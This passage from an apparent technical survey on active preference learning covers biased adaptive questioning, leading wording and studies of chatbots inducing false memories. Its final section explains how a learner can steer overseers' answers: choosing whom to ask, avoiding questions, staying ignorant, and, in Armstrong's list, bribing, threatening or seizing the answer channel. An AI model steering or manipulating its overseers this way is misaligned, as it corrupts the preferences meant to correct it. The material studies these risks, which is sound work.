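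where S is the probability that the software picks a particular question. The software can't see w. It sees only the earlier questions and answers, so S is the same number under every hypothesis about w. Multiplying every hypothesis by the same number does not change which one fits best, and the S terms drop out.

The reply does not deny that the bias exists. Liu, Otter and Allenby simulate a three-question interview in a shorter version, published in the conference proceedings of Sawtooth Software (2008). The true partworths are 1 and 2, but estimating each person's partworths separately by least squares gives averages of 1.198 and 2.406. They argue that these averages are taken over many imaginary interviews, whereas an analyst has one actual set of answers and should ask which partworths make those answers probable.

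In the laptop bag example, suppose 100 people share the true partworths of 20 and 15, and half of them make each error. Estimating each person separately and averaging gives 25 and 20, as before. Fitting a single pair of partworths to all 200 answers gives 20 and 15, because the errors in the first answers cancel and the second answers measure each feature correctly. But an estimate from only one customer's two answers will still be too high on average, because there are no other customers' errors to offset that customer's.

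Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to choices between options in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*. They distinguish an unbiased estimate, which is right on average even in a small sample, from a consistent one, which approaches the truth as the data grow. The likelihood argument supports consistency, under three conditions:

1. The analysis includes every answer that influenced the choice of questions.
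2. Each question depends only on recorded questions and answers, or on things unrelated to what the person wants, such as a coin toss. The opening questions must meet this condition too.
3. The answer model gives the correct probability of each answer to each question, including any differences between people and changes over time.

Danaf and colleagues tested the first condition by simulating 10,000 people who chose among monthly travel plans. The first two menus were random, and a recommender system picked the later ones to suit each person's earlier choices. The simulated people valued access to public transport at $100 a month on average. The estimate from the first three menus was $96, but the estimate from the third menu alone was $191. Leaving out the first two menus mattered less as more choices accumulated. The estimate from menus 3 to 16 was $100, although some other estimates were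 still off.

A developer could break this condition by training a new reward model only on recent comparisons that an older model chose. The second condition fails if a researcher changes the next question because an overseer hesitated, but doesn't record the hesitation.

Danaf and colleagues attribute the bias in Hauser and Toubia's simulation to the analysis, which broke the first condition by leaving out the importance ratings that the software had used to choose questions. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two-feature model uses every answer and still overestimates each person's partworths. But Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) did accept the advice. Their study of wine buyers, *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, used importance ratings both to choose questions and to estimate partworths, and cited Liu, Otter and Allenby as the reason.

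### When human error depends on the question

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because people's mistakes depend on what they are looking at. Suppose a learner compares a careful driving style with a fast one, and the careful style is really worth 1 more to the overseer. The overseer overrates the careful style by 0.5 in daytime videos and underrates it by 0.5 in night videos, where hazards are hard to see. The learner uses a Bradley-Terry model of the overseer's answers, with a single gap in worth for all videos.

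If the learner asks about day and night equally often, the overseer chooses the careful style 82% of the time by day and 62% by night, or 72% overall. The learner infers a gap of 0.94, which is nearly right. Now suppose the learner has little night footage, so its acquisition function selects night videos for 90% of its questions. The overseer then chooses the careful style 64% of the time overall, and the learner infers a gap of 0.58.

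This learner keeps every answer and chooses questions only from recorded data, so it meets the first two conditions. More answers would only narrow its estimate around 0.58. Giving the model separate gaps for day and night would reveal the difference, but the designers would have to suspect it first.

Language models that judge in place of human overseers can fail in the same way. Such a judge is calibrated if, when it gives option A a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer A 70% of the time. A judge can be calibrated over ordinary comparisons because its errors balance out, but *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that they may not balance out over the comparisons a learner selects.

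There is some direct evidence that human error varies with the question. Hauser and Toubia estimated that errors in the laptop bag study were 16% larger on adaptive questions than on fixed ones, but this figure doesn't measure the direction of the errors. With numerical answers, larger random errors mostly make a learner overconfident, while errors that tend in one direction, as in the driving example, shift its estimate.

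The answer model can also be wrong about the shape of people's preferences. Suppose an overseer rates how unpleasant a robot's speed is, and the true rating is the square of the speed, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner assumes the relationship is a straight line, which it can learn most efficiently by asking only about speeds 0 and 1. It then concludes that half speed is half as unpleasant as full speed, when it is actually a quarter as unpleasant. A learner that asked about evenly spread speeds would also fit a straight line, but its average squared error over all speeds would be a sixth as large.

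Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, using learners that choose questions by information gain. In models like the straight line, the best questions don't depend on the answers, so the learner could write the whole list in advance. This bias therefore has a different cause from the winner's curse, and replacing the errors with new ones would not remove it. Sloman and colleagues found that the bias gets worse the further the model is from the truth and that assuming noisier answers reduces it. They found the same pattern in a simulated experiment on learning preferences.

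Preferences that change from one question to the next also break the third condition, unless the model allows for the changes. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active learning then beat random questions only if the changes were small. This was true even when the changes faded as the overseer answered more questions.

### Correcting for the choice of questions

If the learner picks from a pool, reweighting the answers can undo some of the distortion. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) explain in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that training normally minimises the average error on the labelled examples. When a learner has picked unusual examples, that average no longer estimates the error over the whole pool. They correct it by giving the example chosen at step m the weight

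v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels and q is the probability with which the learner picked that example at that step. If the learner picks at random, every weight is 1. If the pool is much larger than the number of labels, the weight is close to 1/(Nq), so an example that was twice as likely to be picked as under random choice counts half as much.

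In the driving example, if the large pool is split equally between day and night, each daytime answer gets a weight of 5 and each night answer a weight of 0.56. With these weights, the share of choices for the careful style returns to 72% and the inferred gap returns to 0.94. These are the results that random questions would have given. They are close to the truth here only because the overseer's day and night errors nearly cancel. An overseer who underrated careful driving in every video would mislead both learners.

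The correction requires every remaining example in the pool to have some chance of selection. A learner that always asks the highest-scoring question does not meet this requirement, but it can do so by occasionally picking at random and recording the selection probabilities.

Removing the bias does not always improve the trained system. The weights improved predictions when Farquhar and colleagues fitted straight lines, but when they trained neural networks to classify images of digits and clothing, performance stayed about the same or got slightly worse. They attribute this to two biases that had partly cancelled each other. A network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error looks too low, while an active learner picks hard examples, which makes the error look too high. Reward models are usually neural networks, so they may not benefit from using the weights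 in training either. Farquhar and colleagues still recommend the weights for measuring how well a finished model performs.

Farquhar and colleagues also reject the claim that a Bayesian learner can ignore the bias, because it assumes that the learner's model is correct. In practice, most researchers ignore the bias. Farquhar and colleagues checked 15 widely cited papers on active learning with neural networks for images, and found that two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

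A learner that writes its own questions can't use these weights unchanged. It has no fixed pool, so N is undefined, and it may have no chance of writing some of the questions that matter. Its designers would first need a sample of the cases the system will handle in use and a way to tell how often the learner asks about each kind.

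## Wording and framing that lead the answer

A learner that shows the overseer two videos of a car can ask "Which driver is better?" or "Don't you agree that the careful driver is better?" The overseer may answer these differently, even though the videos and what the overseer wants are the same. In the driving example, asking mostly about night videos distorted the learner's estimate. Slanted wording could distort it just as much, even with a balanced set of videos.

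### Leading, informing and directing attention

*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) defines a leading question as one whose form or content suggests the desired answer to a witness or leads the witness to it. The idea comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer usually has an answer in mind. A learning system can lead its overseer by accident, so for learning systems it is more useful to define a leading question by its effect on the answer.

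Write

P(a | q, f, w)

for the probability of answer a, where q is the content of the query (the options and the facts about them), f is the wording, and w is what the overseer wants. The usual answer models leave out f. A query is leading if its wording makes this probability different from what it would be under a neutral wording, with q and w unchanged. A neutral wording presents the same options and facts, doesn't hint at an expected answer, and takes nothing for granted that the overseer might dispute.

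Comparing a query with a neutral question that includes the relevant facts shows whether the query is leading or informative. Suppose a delivery robot asks which of two routes is better and adds that the first one passes a school. The remark may change the answer, but the query is informative because a neutral question that mentioned the school would change the answer too. If the second route also passes a school and the robot doesn't mention it, the query is leading even though everything in it is true, because a neutral question would have to mention both schools.

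A query can also direct attention, for instance by asking the overseer to compare how close each route comes to pedestrians. This changes how much each fact counts in the answer without adding any facts. It helps if the overseer had overlooked the pedestrians, but if they had already considered them and thought them unimportant, it may produce an answer that doesn't reflect what they want.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent a leading query with one extra term:

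P(A over B) = exp(r(A) + b) / (exp(r(A) + b) + exp(r(B)))

Here b is how strongly the wording favors A. If A is worth 1 more than B, the overseer chooses A 73% of the time under a neutral wording, where b is 0, and 88% of the time when b is 1. A learner that ignores b will conclude from the 88% that A is worth 2 more than B. More answers won't reveal the mistake if the wording never changes, just as they won't reveal the effect of option order if the options always appear in the same order.

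To measure b, researchers can give the neutral version to some people and the suspect version to others. The groups should not overlap, since someone who has answered one version may repeat that answer or react against it in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 73% to 88% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 105 answers to each version.

The same push from the wording has a larger effect when the options are close in value. When b is 1, the chance of choosing A rises from 50% to 73% if the options are equally good, but only from 95% to 98% if A is already worth 3 more. Wording is therefore most likely to decide the answer when the overseer has little other reason to prefer either option.

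### A verb in a question about speed

Loftus and Palmer tested this by asking people to judge the speed of cars, which most people do badly. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, they asked nine of the students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and asked the others the same question with one of four alternative verbs.

| Verb in the question | Average estimate (mph) | Difference from "hit" (mph) |
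|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 31.8 | −2.2 |
| Hit | 34.0 | 0 |
| Bumped | 38.1 | +4.1 |
| Collided | 39.3 | +5.3 |
| Smashed | 40.8 | +6.8 |

The choice of verb moved the average speed estimate by up to 9 mph, while the real speed had almost no effect. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for the crash at 20 mph and 37.9 mph for the two at 40 mph. The students would have been wrong under any wording, so a neutral question avoids adding an error of its own but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

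Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations. The verb might have influenced only the answer of a student who was unsure whether to say 30 or 40, or it might have changed how the student remembered the crash. They showed 150 students another accident, then asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question, and the remaining 50 nothing about speed. A week later, they asked all the students, "Did you see any broken glass?" There had been none, but 16 of the students who had read "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 who had read "hit" and 6 who had not been asked about speed.

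The higher speed estimates explain only part of this difference. Among students who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of those who read "smashed" remembered glass, compared with 9% of those who read "hit". Loftus and Palmer propose that people merge what they saw with information from the question and can no longer tell the two apart.

A learner that asks a leading question may not be able to undo its effect with a neutral follow-up. The question about glass didn't suggest an answer and came a week later, but the verb in the earlier question still affected the replies. If an overseer answers several questions in a row, one badly worded question could affect the answers to later ones.

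These students were recalling an event they could not watch again. An overseer comparing two clips can often replay them, so the wording should have less effect on what they think they saw. But no recording can show them how much a minute saved is worth compared with a frightened pedestrian.

### Chatbots and robots as interviewers

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, repeated the witness experiment with a machine asking the questions. They showed 200 people a two-and-a-half-minute silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on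 foot.

Some people answered these questions on an online form, and others in a chat with an "AI police chatbot" that followed a fixed script. For a third group, a language model also responded to each answer. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with the person and reinforce what they said. When someone said there was a camera, the model told them they were correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised their attention to detail.

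| Questioning before the memory test | False memories immediately, out of five | False memories after one week, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Online form | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
| Chatbot that also responded to answers | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

Putting the questions in a chat instead of a form made no significant difference, but adding the agreeable responses raised the rate of false memories by 9.6 percentage points. That is nearly as much as the 10.8-point difference between the online form and no questioning, so what a learner writes after an answer can matter about as much as how it words the question. People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had not been questioned, and they were still more confident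 a week later.

The experiment shows how a language model can affect a witness when someone sets it up to mislead. The researchers wrote the false details and ordered the model to agree, so the figures don't measure how often a model would do either on its own. Another limitation is that the comparison group answered no questions before the test. A group that answered neutral questions about the same details would have separated the effect of the false details from the effect of thinking about the robbery again.

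An earlier experiment suggests that people may resist a machine's false suggestions. *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes a study in which interviewers mentioned objects that had not been in the scene and later asked about them. When the interviewers were human, witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of people who received no false information. When a small humanoid robot called NAO followed the same script, the false information had no effect. The researcher, Cindy Bethel, had told the human interviewers to behave as robotically as possible.

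A general distrust of machines doesn't easily explain the difference between the two studies, since even the online form misled people in the later one. The robot may have lacked the authority of a police chatbot or a research form. Whatever the reason, designers can't rely on people to discount a leading question just because a machine asks it.

A question can also lead the answer through its assumptions, even when nobody intends to persuade anyone. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, studied robots that ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity in an order, before any moral reasoning takes place. Some participants watched a video in which a person tells a humanoid robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asks whether to knock over the one on the left or the one on the right. The question implies that knocking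 over one of them would be fine. Other participants saw the robot ask the same kind of question after being told to inspect a computer.

Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, both before and after the video. Jackson and Williams found that the exchange about knocking one over weakened participants' own sense that this would be wrong, at least in that setting, and misled them about what the robot considered acceptable. But nobody gave a harmful order in the other video, so hearing a person give one may account for some of the effect.

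Comparisons can carry the same implication. An overseer who has to choose between two dishonest sales pitches may come to think of one as acceptable, and the learner can't tell from the choice that this has happened.

### Suggesting an answer

Designers often add information to a question because they expect it to improve the answers. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, studied how different kinds of information affect whether people answer a robot correctly. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, identified the five most popular additions: the system's uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of that context, a predicted answer, and a request for feedback. They tested these on people labelling their own activities and on people sorting strangers' emails into folders.

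The predicted answer is the riskiest of these additions because it shows the overseer which answer the learner expects. Suppose an unaided overseer is right 80% of the time. When the learner shows its predictions, the overseer accepts half of them without checking and answers the remaining questions as before. If the predictions are right 90% of the time, the overseer's accuracy rises to 85%, so showing them seems to help.

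However, the overseer's answer matters most when the learner's prediction is wrong, and in those cases the overseer's accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. An active learner also tends to ask about cases it can't predict. If its predictions on those cases are right only half the time, the overseer's accuracy on them drops to 65%. A test on ordinary cases could therefore show that suggestions improve accuracy, even though they reduce it on the questions the learner asks.

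### Telling the overseer what to focus on

Merker and colleagues' robot arm adds notes to its questions that name a feature the robot is uncertain about. These notes draw attention to that feature without suggesting which option is better.

When the robot adds a note, its answer model counts only the named feature. To write this as a formula, for each feature let w be how much the overseer cares about it, d the difference between the two trajectories on it, and β how much attention the overseer pays to it. The gap in worth that determines the choice is then

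β₁w₁d₁ + β₂w₂d₂ + β₃w₃d₃ + …

Every β has the same positive value until a note sets it to zero for all the features it doesn't name.

A small example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose path A is better than path B by 2 because it stays further from the person, but worse by 3 because it passes close to the laptop. With β at 1 for both features, the total gap is −1 and the overseer chooses A 27% of the time. If a note makes them consider only the distance to the person, the gap is 2 and they choose A 88% of the time. The note reverses the usual answer, but it does no harm if the learner knows that the answer is only about that distance, because it then correctly infers a gap of 2 for that feature.

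Now suppose the overseer can't help giving the laptop half its usual weight. The gap becomes 2 − 1.5, or 0.5, and the overseer chooses A 62% of the time. The learner still assumes the overseer ignored the laptop, so it estimates that the distance to the person is worth 0.5, a quarter of the true figure. The overseer tried to follow an honest instruction, but the learner modeled the instruction's effect incorrectly.

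Notes also caused problems in simulations where the artificial overseer followed them perfectly. When the learner was unsure about one feature, notes helped for the first few questions, and then its performance declined. When Merker and colleagues added notes to a standard learner, it levelled off at a lower score than the same learner without notes in all four settings. Answers about a single feature don't show the learner how to balance it against the rest. The learner also limits the overall size of its weights, so as the weight on the named feature grew, the weights on features it had already learned shrank.

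The 12 human participants did better with notes. Each taught the robot under four conditions, with and without notes, and with and without a correction to the robot's starting beliefs. The correction made the robot treat the poorly taught feature as unknown. After ten questions per task, notes alone had improved the result about as much as the correction alone, and the two together worked best. Perceived workload fell from about 25 to about 17 with notes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

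This seems to conflict with the simulations, in which the standard learner ended up worse off with notes. A likely reason is that the simulated overseer could easily weigh every feature at once, which people find hard, so it gained nothing from a narrower question. Even so, participants' rankings showed no significant preference for the conditions with notes. One said it was "definitely easier to teach the robot" when they knew what it was unclear about, while another liked deciding for themselves how to balance the features. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the notes as the robot resolves its uncertainty, but they have not tested when to do so or whether changing the instruction partway would confuse people.

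The study cannot show whether the notes would change what people want, because Merker and colleagues gave participants four goals instead of asking for their own preferences. The robot was supposed to hold the mug level, carry it low over the table, and keep well clear of both the laptop and the person. The researchers repeated these goals before each condition and measured how well the robot recovered them. At home, someone might not care how close a mug comes to their laptop until a robot has asked them about it ten times. The note is truthful about the robot's uncertainty, but it also implies that the distance matters.

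The notes in the human study also named the right feature every time, because the researchers told the learner which one it lacked. In the simulations, the learner had to work out which feature was missing and sometimes chose one it had already learned well. A note based on such a mistake would draw people's attention away from the feature the robot needed to learn, and the answer model would then treat their answers as containing no information about that feature.

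### When a language model writes the questions

When a language model finds out what people want through conversation, a single sentence can inform them, direct their attention and lead their answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write three kinds of questions: invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article they might want to read, general yes-or-no questions, and open-ended questions.

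The researchers recruited 388 people for tests in three areas: recommending articles, deciding when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Participants spent five minutes either answering the model's questions or describing their preferences another way, such as in a short paragraph. They then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from these responses. Answering the model's questions led to better final predictions than writing a paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, and people generally found it no more demanding.

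The paragraphs had problems too. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The model's questions can remind people of cases they had forgotten, and participants said that the conversations raised considerations they had not anticipated. This is one of the method's main benefits, but it also makes it hard to tell when a question is leading. If a question about a starving child changes someone's mind about theft, they may have discovered what they already believed or responded to a sympathetic example. A neutral version would also have to include other cases, which somebody would have to choose.

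Some of the questions in the published transcripts are leading. One asks how the participant views the role of "societal systems and structures" in creating situations where someone might feel compelled to steal bread. The question assumes that society has such a role and that the thief acts under pressure. A participant who thinks theft is a matter of personal choice has to dispute the question before answering it.

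Accurate predictions don't show that such questions are harmless. Li and colleagues compare GPT-4's predictions with the judgements people make after the conversation. Those predictions would improve whether the model had learned what people already wanted or the conversation had moved people towards what the model expected.

Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the conversations had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who answered "yes" after talking to the model with the share who did so after writing a paragraph. The shares were similar, and the researchers saw no sign of a shift.

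This evidence is useful, especially because it comes from real people expressing their own views, but it could miss fairly large effects. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants in each area. With 75 people from the three kinds of conversation and 25 who wrote paragraphs, the share answering "yes" to a single case would have to change by about 23 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A smaller push in the same direction on every case might still be detectable when all the cases are analyzed together. But if the conversations pushed some people toward "yes" and others toward "no", the shares could stay the same even though many people changed their minds.

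Later systems train the model to ask better questions, often with another model giving the answers. In Dou and Liu (2025), *TO-GATE*, a language model called the questioner receives a task, such as recommending a book, and asks about the user's tastes. A second model, the role-player, answers from a written description of an imaginary user. A third, the oracle, uses that description to write the ideal response to the task. The questioner holds ten conversations for each task and user. Training then favours questions from the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable over questions from the one that makes it least probable.

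Dou and Liu report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods on standard tests, with GPT-4 judging the final responses. The training gives some protection against questions that mislead the role-player, because an answer that contradicts the description will usually make the ideal response less probable. But the description is fixed before the conversation starts, so the setup can't measure whether a question would change a person's tastes or help them form a new preference.

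It also doesn't show how people respond to a suggestion. A trained questioner might learn to ask "You'd like something with rigorous science in it, wouldn't you?" because a role-player whose description mentions hard science fiction says yes and one whose description mentions romance says no. A real person with no strong view might say yes out of politeness. Li and colleagues also tried replacing their participants with simulated ones. GPT-4 imitated people well when judging articles and email addresses, but not when judging whether it was right to steal bread, where sympathetic framing seems most likely to matter.

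## When the learner gains from a particular answer

A leading question can distort an answer even if the learner gains nothing from the distortion. The danger is greater when one answer would give the learner a higher score than another. If the learner is maximising that score, it can do better by steering, which means choosing questions for the answers they will produce instead of for what they will reveal.

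This motive arises when the overseer's answers set a goal, that goal later determines the learner's score, and the learner picks its queries to maximise that score. Suppose a delivery robot asks its overseer to compare a careful drive with a fast one, and the answer settles which style will earn reward. The robot can earn 6 points an hour if careful driving is the goal and 10 if fast driving is. In the earlier driving example, the overseer chose the careful style 82% of the time in daytime videos and 62% of the time in night videos. If the robot asks about a daytime video, its expected score is

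0.82 × 6 + 0.18 × 10 = 6.72

and if it asks about a night video, its expected score is

0.62 × 6 + 0.38 × 10 = 7.52

A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore ask about the night video. Both videos are real, the wording is neutral and the overseer answers honestly.

A learner that chooses questions by information gain does not try to get a particular answer. It might also ask about the night video, but it would still do so if fast driving earned 2 points instead of 10. With that change, the steering robot would ask about the daytime video instead.

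Bıyık and colleagues' robots choose their questions with a formula and optimise their behaviour in a separate, later step. An incentive to seek particular answers can arise when a single system does both. For example, an assistant trained to maximise its users' final ratings may also decide what to ask them about their wishes.

### Cake or death

Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes an early version of the problem. An agent that is still learning its goals already acts on some goals. If it can predict how its programmer will answer "Should I do action A?", it may gain by skipping the question or asking it differently.

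Armstrong lists ways an agent could influence the answers it gets. It could choose which people to ask, or wait until they are tired. It could use ambiguous terms, leading questions or carefully chosen scenarios. For example, people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from examples could ask about whichever version gives it the example it needs. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel that carries their answers.

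His main example, Cake or Death, is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent assigns probability one half to each of two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 under the matching goal. Before acting, it can ask which goal is right.

A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its current goals, which are split evenly between baking cakes and causing deaths. If it doesn't ask which goal is right, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear "cake" and bake one, which it now values at 0.5, or hear "death" and cause three, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask. An agent that judged each outcome by the goal it would have after hearing the answer would value asking at 0.5 ×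 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it would ask.

But this correction fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that the programmer will say "cake", but its goal changes only when it hears the word. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent again avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes or cause only one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would give up some value to hear "cake".

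The fault is that hearing the answer changes the agent's goal but knowing it in advance does not. Beliefs about facts should not work this way, since someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince them it is going to rain should already expect rain. Armstrong proposes the same rule for goals. For every goal u and every action a,

average of P(u is correct) after a = P(u is correct) now

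He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent may become certain of one goal after asking, but no action can make it expect to end up more confident in a goal than it is now.

An agent can obey even this rule and still gain by not asking. Suppose it can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. Without asking, it expects to make three of the easier thing, worth 1.5. If it knows that its programmer would say the right goal is the harder one, it expects that asking would lead it to make one of that thing, worth 1, so it does better not to ask. It still obeys the rule, because the probability of "cake" averages one half whether or not it asks. To prevent this, Armstrong requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy to make". He adds that it isn't clear how to build such an agent and that the requirement may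 be too strong.

His alternative is to compensate the agent when its goal changes. If the goal changes from u to v, the agent receives a constant equal to the score it could have expected if u had stayed in place, minus the score it now expects under v. An agent that expected 1.5 before hearing "cake" and 1 afterwards would receive 0.5, so it would neither gain nor lose from the change.

The compensation removes the agent's motive to steer the answer, but also any reason to ask for one. Another drawback, Armstrong notes, is that the agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present goal.

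### Asking a parent about a career

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that works "online", meaning that it pursues its goal while still learning what it is. In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker goal, while being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor goal, because banking brings rewards more easily.

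Whether the child can steer depends on what it believes about its parents.

| What the parents would say | Chance of the banker goal if the child asks the mother | Chance if it asks the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor", like two separate coin tosses | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
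| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

The environment μ is, here, what each parent would say. The history h is everything the learner has done and observed, and a reward function R assigns a value to each history. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function after each complete history. A policy π is the learner's rule for choosing actions.

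Let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. A learning process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) × e(h), summed over all complete histories h,

is the same for every policy π, at every point in the interaction. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable. In the last row of the table, asking the mother makes this average the banker's reward function and asking the father makes it the doctor's. The child therefore expects 10 from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning, because the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

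Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. There must be some rule that assigns goals to environments, P(R | μ), such that for every history

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

The history then matters only as evidence about the environment, which the learner can't change. If the parents always agree, the rule is that the right goal is whatever both would say, so asking either parent tells the child which environment it is in.

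No such rule exists when each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", this environment is still possible and the child is certain of the banker goal, so the rule must assign that goal to this environment with certainty. But if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires the rule to assign the doctor goal with certainty, and it can't do both.

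The child follows the same procedure in all three cases, so nobody can tell from the procedure alone whether a process is riggable. A child that treats its parents' answers as coin tosses might overhear them at dinner and discover that they disagree. It could then choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Likewise, a learner that gets better at predicting its overseers gets more opportunities to steer the process.

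### Reversing a goal without changing the average

An unriggable process can still be open to manipulation, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example. If a coin lands heads, the learner plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the learner plays black and gets a reward of 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the learner can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing.

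The swap leaves the probability of each reward function at one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the learner playing white earns its point when black wins, which is the opposite of what its designers intended. Losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the learner does best by swapping.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a different set of environments. Both make the same predictions about what the learner will observe and give the same average reward function after every complete history, so the same policies are best under both.

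The child with the coin-toss parents shows how this works. Write B and D for the banker's and doctor's reward functions. The equivalent process assigns 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker", 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say "doctor", and 0.5B + 0.5D if they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average is

0.5 × (1.5B − 0.5D) + 0.5 × (0.5B + 0.5D) = B

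which is what the original process gives. The other three answers work out in the same way.

This equivalence offers limited reassurance, because a goal that depends only on facts outside the learner's control can still depend on them in the wrong way. If both parents would say "banker", the child's goal includes a penalty for doing well as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. The theorem also covers the chess player, so losing on purpose is the best policy under some uninfluenceable process.

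### Giving up reward to get a preferred answer

A riggable process can lead a learner to take actions that are worse under every goal it might have. Armstrong and colleagues return to the child whose mother will certainly say "banker" and whose father will certainly say "doctor", and add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother.

| Action | Value under the banker goal | Value under the doctor goal |
|---|---|---|
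| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Under either goal, the child scores 1 point less if it asks the mother instead of the father. But asking the mother gives the child the banker goal and a score of 9, while asking the father gives it the doctor goal and a score of 1. The child therefore asks the mother, and would do so for any penalty below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that a learner with an unriggable process never does this if it follows the best policy for that process, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the goals would lead to such a sacrifice. Relabelling changes which reward function each outcome of the learning process stands for, but not how the outcomes depend on histories. A riggable process that does no harm with its present goals may therefore become harmful when designers reuse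 it with others.

They also tested the career example in a simulated grid of 12 squares. The learner starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. A pile of money, worth 10 under the banker goal, is one square north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor goal, is one square south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the learner reaches settles its goal, and if it asks neither, its goal stays an equal mixture of banker and doctor.

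Armstrong and colleagues defined the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary learner, whose goal changes when it hears an answer, with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say. Both used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth. The table shows the score of the best policy in each case.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Score by its own goal | Score by the correct goal | Score of the other learner |
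|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each "banker" or "doctor", like two separate coin tosses | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

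In the first row, the ordinary learner can predict the mother's answer but still spends five turns getting it, because it takes on the full banker goal only after hearing the answer. The other learner goes straight to the money, which is better under both goals, so asking the question is another sacrifice of reward with certainty.

In the second row, the ordinary learner would get the doctor goal and a score below 1 if it asked. If it doesn't ask, it can take the money and count half its value, for a score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The money is worth nothing under the correct goal, so the true score is −0.1. The learner steers by staying ignorant, which it can do only because the designers let it act without asking. It can't steer by choosing whom to ask, because both parents would give the same answer.

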